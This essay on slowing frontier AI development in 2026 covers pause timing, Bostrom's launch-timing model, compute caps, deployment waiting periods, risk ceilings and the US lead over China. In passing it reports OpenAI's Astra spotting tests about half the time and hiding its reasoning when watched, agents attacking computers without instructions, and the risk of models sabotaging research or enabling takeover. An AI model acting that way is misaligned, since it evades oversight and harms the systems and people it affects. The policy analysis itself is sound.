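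Soares wants delay now. He has argued that some AI safety work has to happen in sequence. If that work needs ten years and powerful AI arrives in six, hiring more researchers won't finish it in time. In that case, a year gained now helps as much as a year gained later. He and Yudkowsky call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computers behind it and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that their treaty would have no end date, though they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

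Stein-Perlman and the AI Futures Project put more value on extra time shortly before dangerous systems arrive. They expect safety researchers to learn most from systems nearly as capable as the dangerous ones, and those systems could also do some of the safety research. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares doing safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

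Capable models can also be harder to study. When outside testers examined OpenAI's Astra, it detected that it was in a test about half the time, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Extra time later is therefore worth more than extra time now only while researchers can trust what they observe. This supports Soares's case for doing some of the work early, especially on how to check a model that can detect when it is being watched.

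Saving delay for later also requires someone to recognise the right moment. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a pause precisely, and that a pause that ends before the critical period may add no time to that period, or may even shorten it. The AI Futures Project adds that a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may still be debating whether AI has reached the agreed level when AI passes a more dangerous one.

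By December 2026, the group wanted to stop AI research as soon as possible. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

### What does waiting cost?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if their risk of death stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy as long as:

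(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

The risk can be as high as 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Waiting is a third option, because safety work can reduce the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. On these assumptions, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

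(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

The table shows how long that takes.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 36 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is better to launch early if safety progress is very slow, because waiting barely helps, or very fast, because waiting soon becomes unnecessary. The last column applies to someone who shares Soares's pessimism. There, even by this calculation, it is better to wait for decades if safety work is slow.

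Bostrom then allows the pace of safety work to vary over time. He expects very fast progress in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, because researchers can examine the real system, and fairly fast progress for about a year after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before releasing it widely.

The calculation counts only people alive now. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake. His model also implies that old or ill people should want AGI sooner. In *full speed ahead*, a 58-year-old critic calls the case for acceleration abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

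Bostrom's plan depends on developers knowing when they have reached AGI and being able to stop there, so a sudden jump would be a serious problem for it. If capability rises sharply at that point, they may pass it before they finish testing the system. Hurrying beforehand would also give them less practice at stopping. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

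In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort. They wanted tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The institute is a policy group that wants the government to prepare now but slow AI only if it has to. It would set risk thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have a reason to move computers and staff to other work, such as serving customers.

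A week after the letter first appeared, the AI Futures Project published four options for the United States.

The first is the temporary pause discussed earlier, which lets companies use their computers only to serve customers, though they can still stockpile training data and make models cheaper to run. It needs little preparation, and the group sees it as a stopgap.

The second option sets minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making AI more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would unintentionally advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on them directly. Regulators would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research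 would then be funding work that every competitor could use. But full publication could discourage companies from using their best methods in safety experiments, so the group would start with a share of about 5 percent and allow some exceptions.

Companies might also get around the 70 percent rule by selling an outside firm access to their models, then buying back the training data it produced with them. The proposal would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' data.

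Under the third option, companies could use an AI model for AI research only once nine months had passed since it finished training. The public could then use a new model before it helped to build the next one, and any sabotage of that work by a new model would be delayed. The rule has a larger effect the faster AI improves. At 14 ECI points a year, a nine-month-old model is 10.5 points behind the newest, and at twice that pace it is 21 points behind. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate out of control therefore have less reason to object to the rule, since they should expect it to slow companies only a little.

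The fourth option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate its chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. In the group's example, rushing through the most dangerous period carries a 75 percent risk, and careful regulation reduces it to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, 40 percent works out to roughly 1 percent per company per month. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly risk, and an AI takeover would be a far worse disaster than a plane crash.

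A risk ceiling lets a company move quickly when its models are safe and makes it stop if it catches one misbehaving. But it depends on judgments that companies could influence and that a government could use to punish a company it disliked. The group first called this the ideal system, though difficult to run well. It has since decided a risk ceiling is the wrong way to slow AI for now, and Lifland cites the poor state of risk assessment.

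### How much time would they gain?

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable. They estimate that capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay runaway AI research by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

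The estimate is consistent with *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, which finds that a company with a tenth of the computing power for research would advance about six times more slowly (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8). If the effect follows the same curve for smaller cuts, a cut from 64 to 15 percent would slow progress about threefold, so six months of progress would take 18 months.

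Such a cap adds most of its time at low levels of capability, as the AI Futures Project admits. This matters if most of the danger comes late, as in Gan's scenario of an 18-month takeoff, where he puts three quarters of it in the last three months. Making every stage take three times as long would add 30 months to the first 15 but only six to the last three.

A government could also slow the growth of computing power. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving that growth also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can do. At METR's latest pace, task length would then double every seven months instead of every 3.6. But the model assumes that better algorithms depend on more computing power for experiments, which rules out runaway progress on existing chips.

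Lifland's estimates for smaller measures are medians with wide uncertainty. In the table, full automation means AI that does all AI research as well as the best people do.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model can help with AI research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
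| Postponing one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15 percent cap on capabilities computing | about a year to runaway AI research |

A short wait before each new model adds up, but postponing a single run gains little because researchers keep improving their methods and can use them once the run begins. If a 42-day delay set progress back by only two or three days, about 94 percent of the delay would be recovered. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but progress would still catch up almost fully after a postponement like this.

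### What did the companies do?

In his September essay, Amodei said that AI's growing ability to build its successors had convinced him to support a slowdown. He also cited an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers without being instructed to. He proposed independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among democratic countries, and then talks with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to using the evaluators.

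Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese state newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejects a pause. He calls it infeasible and says it would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. As Lifland quotes it, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait.

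Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the company wanted stronger safeguards first and was not responding to an incident. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with over 100 more employees to follow, while smaller research projects continued. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

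Moving staff from capabilities to safety may matter more than the six weeks, because the effect lasts as long as they stay in safety work.

OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks earlier in the autumn, after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours reports that the company used the time to tighten security and run more tests. The testers then said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A delay is worth much less if the company will release the model whatever it finds. OpenAI's rules also allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

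On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all companies would share. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that companies would not cross them until researchers could monitor and understand AI well enough to reach an agreed milestone. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

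perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity.

Unlike a cap on computing power, a perplexity limit also restricts improvements from better algorithms. But reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone would push companies towards those paths and could make progress less even. Pachocki also mentions other measurements, which would need to capture those gains.

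### Would China catch up?

The best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. It quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying "every month counts". Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

Part of China's pace depends on America's, though. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have already proved, and buy training materials after prices fall. In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China was six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without these advantages. America's true lead may be about two months longer, because American companies keep their best models private for a while.

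If American companies kept each model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries might then hardly change, but delaying releases doesn't slow progress at the frontier.

ChinaTalk expects a limit on computing power to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the computing advantage, a fourfold advantage would still give them a lead of 6.5 months, so they could cut the computing power they use for research by three quarters and lose only half of that lead.

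The American lead is still small. China makes up about half of its 13-month disadvantage by copying. Under a cap, the United States would eventually lead by about three months if China kept making up half, or lose its lead if copying always saved China six and a half months. China would probably have less to copy if American companies slowed down, and the lead would take time to shrink, so a temporary cap seems acceptable. A cap lasting many years would probably need China's agreement.

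The AI Futures Project takes a similar view. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies. If those companies race to build a far more capable model, China may steal it soon afterwards, so slowing down to improve security might even lengthen the American lead.

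Governments may never accept this reasoning. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing comes more from impressions of China's progress than from measurements of it. If so, a longer lead won't by itself make a slowdown acceptable.

### Lifting a limit in steps

The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. This is a reasonable safeguard against losing the lead, but it could also end the slowdown suddenly, which AI Impacts identifies as a condition for a later jump. This would happen in a crisis, when nobody would want to go slowly.

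Raising limits gradually avoids this. Take the earlier example of a two-year ceiling, which left companies able to do training runs 16 times as large as the rules allowed because their chips grew fourfold a year. If the ceiling then rises faster than the supply of chips, the backlog clears after:

years to clear the backlog = ln(backlog) ÷ ln(yearly growth of the ceiling ÷ yearly growth of chips)

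The next table uses the same assumptions as that example, with computing power supplying 44 percent of normal progress.

| How the ceiling ends | Time to clear the backlog | Progress meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Removed at once | a few training runs | about 12 extra ECI points |
| Rises 16-fold a year | 2 years | 20 points a year |
| Rises 8-fold a year | 4 years | 17 points a year |
| Rises 4-fold a year | never | 14 points a year |

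In the second and third rows, AI returns to its old path without a jump, but the delay is eventually lost. In the last row, AI permanently stays almost 11 months behind, and the overhang of unused computing power remains. A government can't keep all of the delay and also use up the overhang, so if it wants a lasting delay, it has to make a sudden repeal unlikely.

If a limit on AI progress has a fixed end date, companies can prepare for that date. Tying the end to a safety milestone avoids this, but progress could still jump if the whole limit is lifted at once. Several milestones, each allowing a small increase, would be safer. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly favours caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes that a government can raise and lower. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also prefers an adjustable pace, because he thinks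 stopping and restarting could leave everyone worse off. But he warns that nobody has yet worked out how to enforce an adjustable pace.

A cap on researchers' share of computing power can end the same way. Raising it from 15 to 64 percent at once would give researchers more than four times as much computing power within days, even though none of the chips had been idle. Five increases of about a third each (to 20, 27, 36, 48 and 64 percent), one every three months, would spread this over 15 months. Paying customers would also slow the change, because a company would lose revenue by taking computers back from them.

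Ending the nine-month rule overnight would cause a jump, though a smaller one, because researchers would move from old models to the newest at once. The government could instead shorten the wait by a month at a time, and stop shortening it if research sped up too much.

### One limit or several?

If a limit covers only one input, companies can make up for it with others. Barnett found that caps on computing power alone would leave much of the search for better algorithms possible. Better models could weaken such caps further by making researchers more productive. If experiments and researchers matter equally, cutting computing power to a quarter halves the speed of research, and making researchers four times as productive restores it.

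A rule that only older models may help with research would hold back that gain. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), two members of the AI Futures Project conclude that caps on research compute slow progress immediately, while waiting periods like this have more effect in the long run. They would use both if politics allowed.

Several limits are harder to evade than one, but more dangerous if they all end at once. In the example above, ending both limits together would give researchers four times the computing power and four times the productivity, making research four times as fast. Ending one and waiting before ending the other would double the speed of research twice, with time to see the effects of the first doubling before the second.

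Either kind of limit depends on knowing what companies do with their computers. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that even a waiting period fails if a company can run the forbidden model on machines nobody monitors. Larsen and Dean would have companies log every job, classify it and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. The same reports would help a government lift limits safely by showing how much computing power was ready to return to research.

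### Slow the leaders or help the laggards?

Most of the 2026 proposals slow only the leading path, software research on large language models. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* is more selective. It proposes putting an international project in charge only of very large training runs aimed at the most dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, designing chips or engineering pathogens. Other companies could still build AI for other purposes.

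Slowing the leading path could make progress more even without bringing powerful AI closer. It gains time immediately, whereas advancing a neglected path loses time at first and may not regain it all later. But one model often does many kinds of work. A company that trains a model to do better medical research may also make it better at AI research, so a rule based on a model's purpose would need tests of what the model can do.

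Helping a lagging research path catch up is still worthwhile when that path protects people. Methods for monitoring models, securing data centres and detecting deception are less developed than they need to be, and moving engineers to work on them, as Anthropic did, helps even if the slowdown is short.

The case for advancing lagging skills is weakest for the last ones AI needs to automate AI research. AI still does poorly on some research tasks that need judgment, and improving its judgment could now remove one of the last things holding back the feedback loop. Advancing robotics is safer because robots take time to build and people can watch them spread, although robots may eventually help build chip factories faster.
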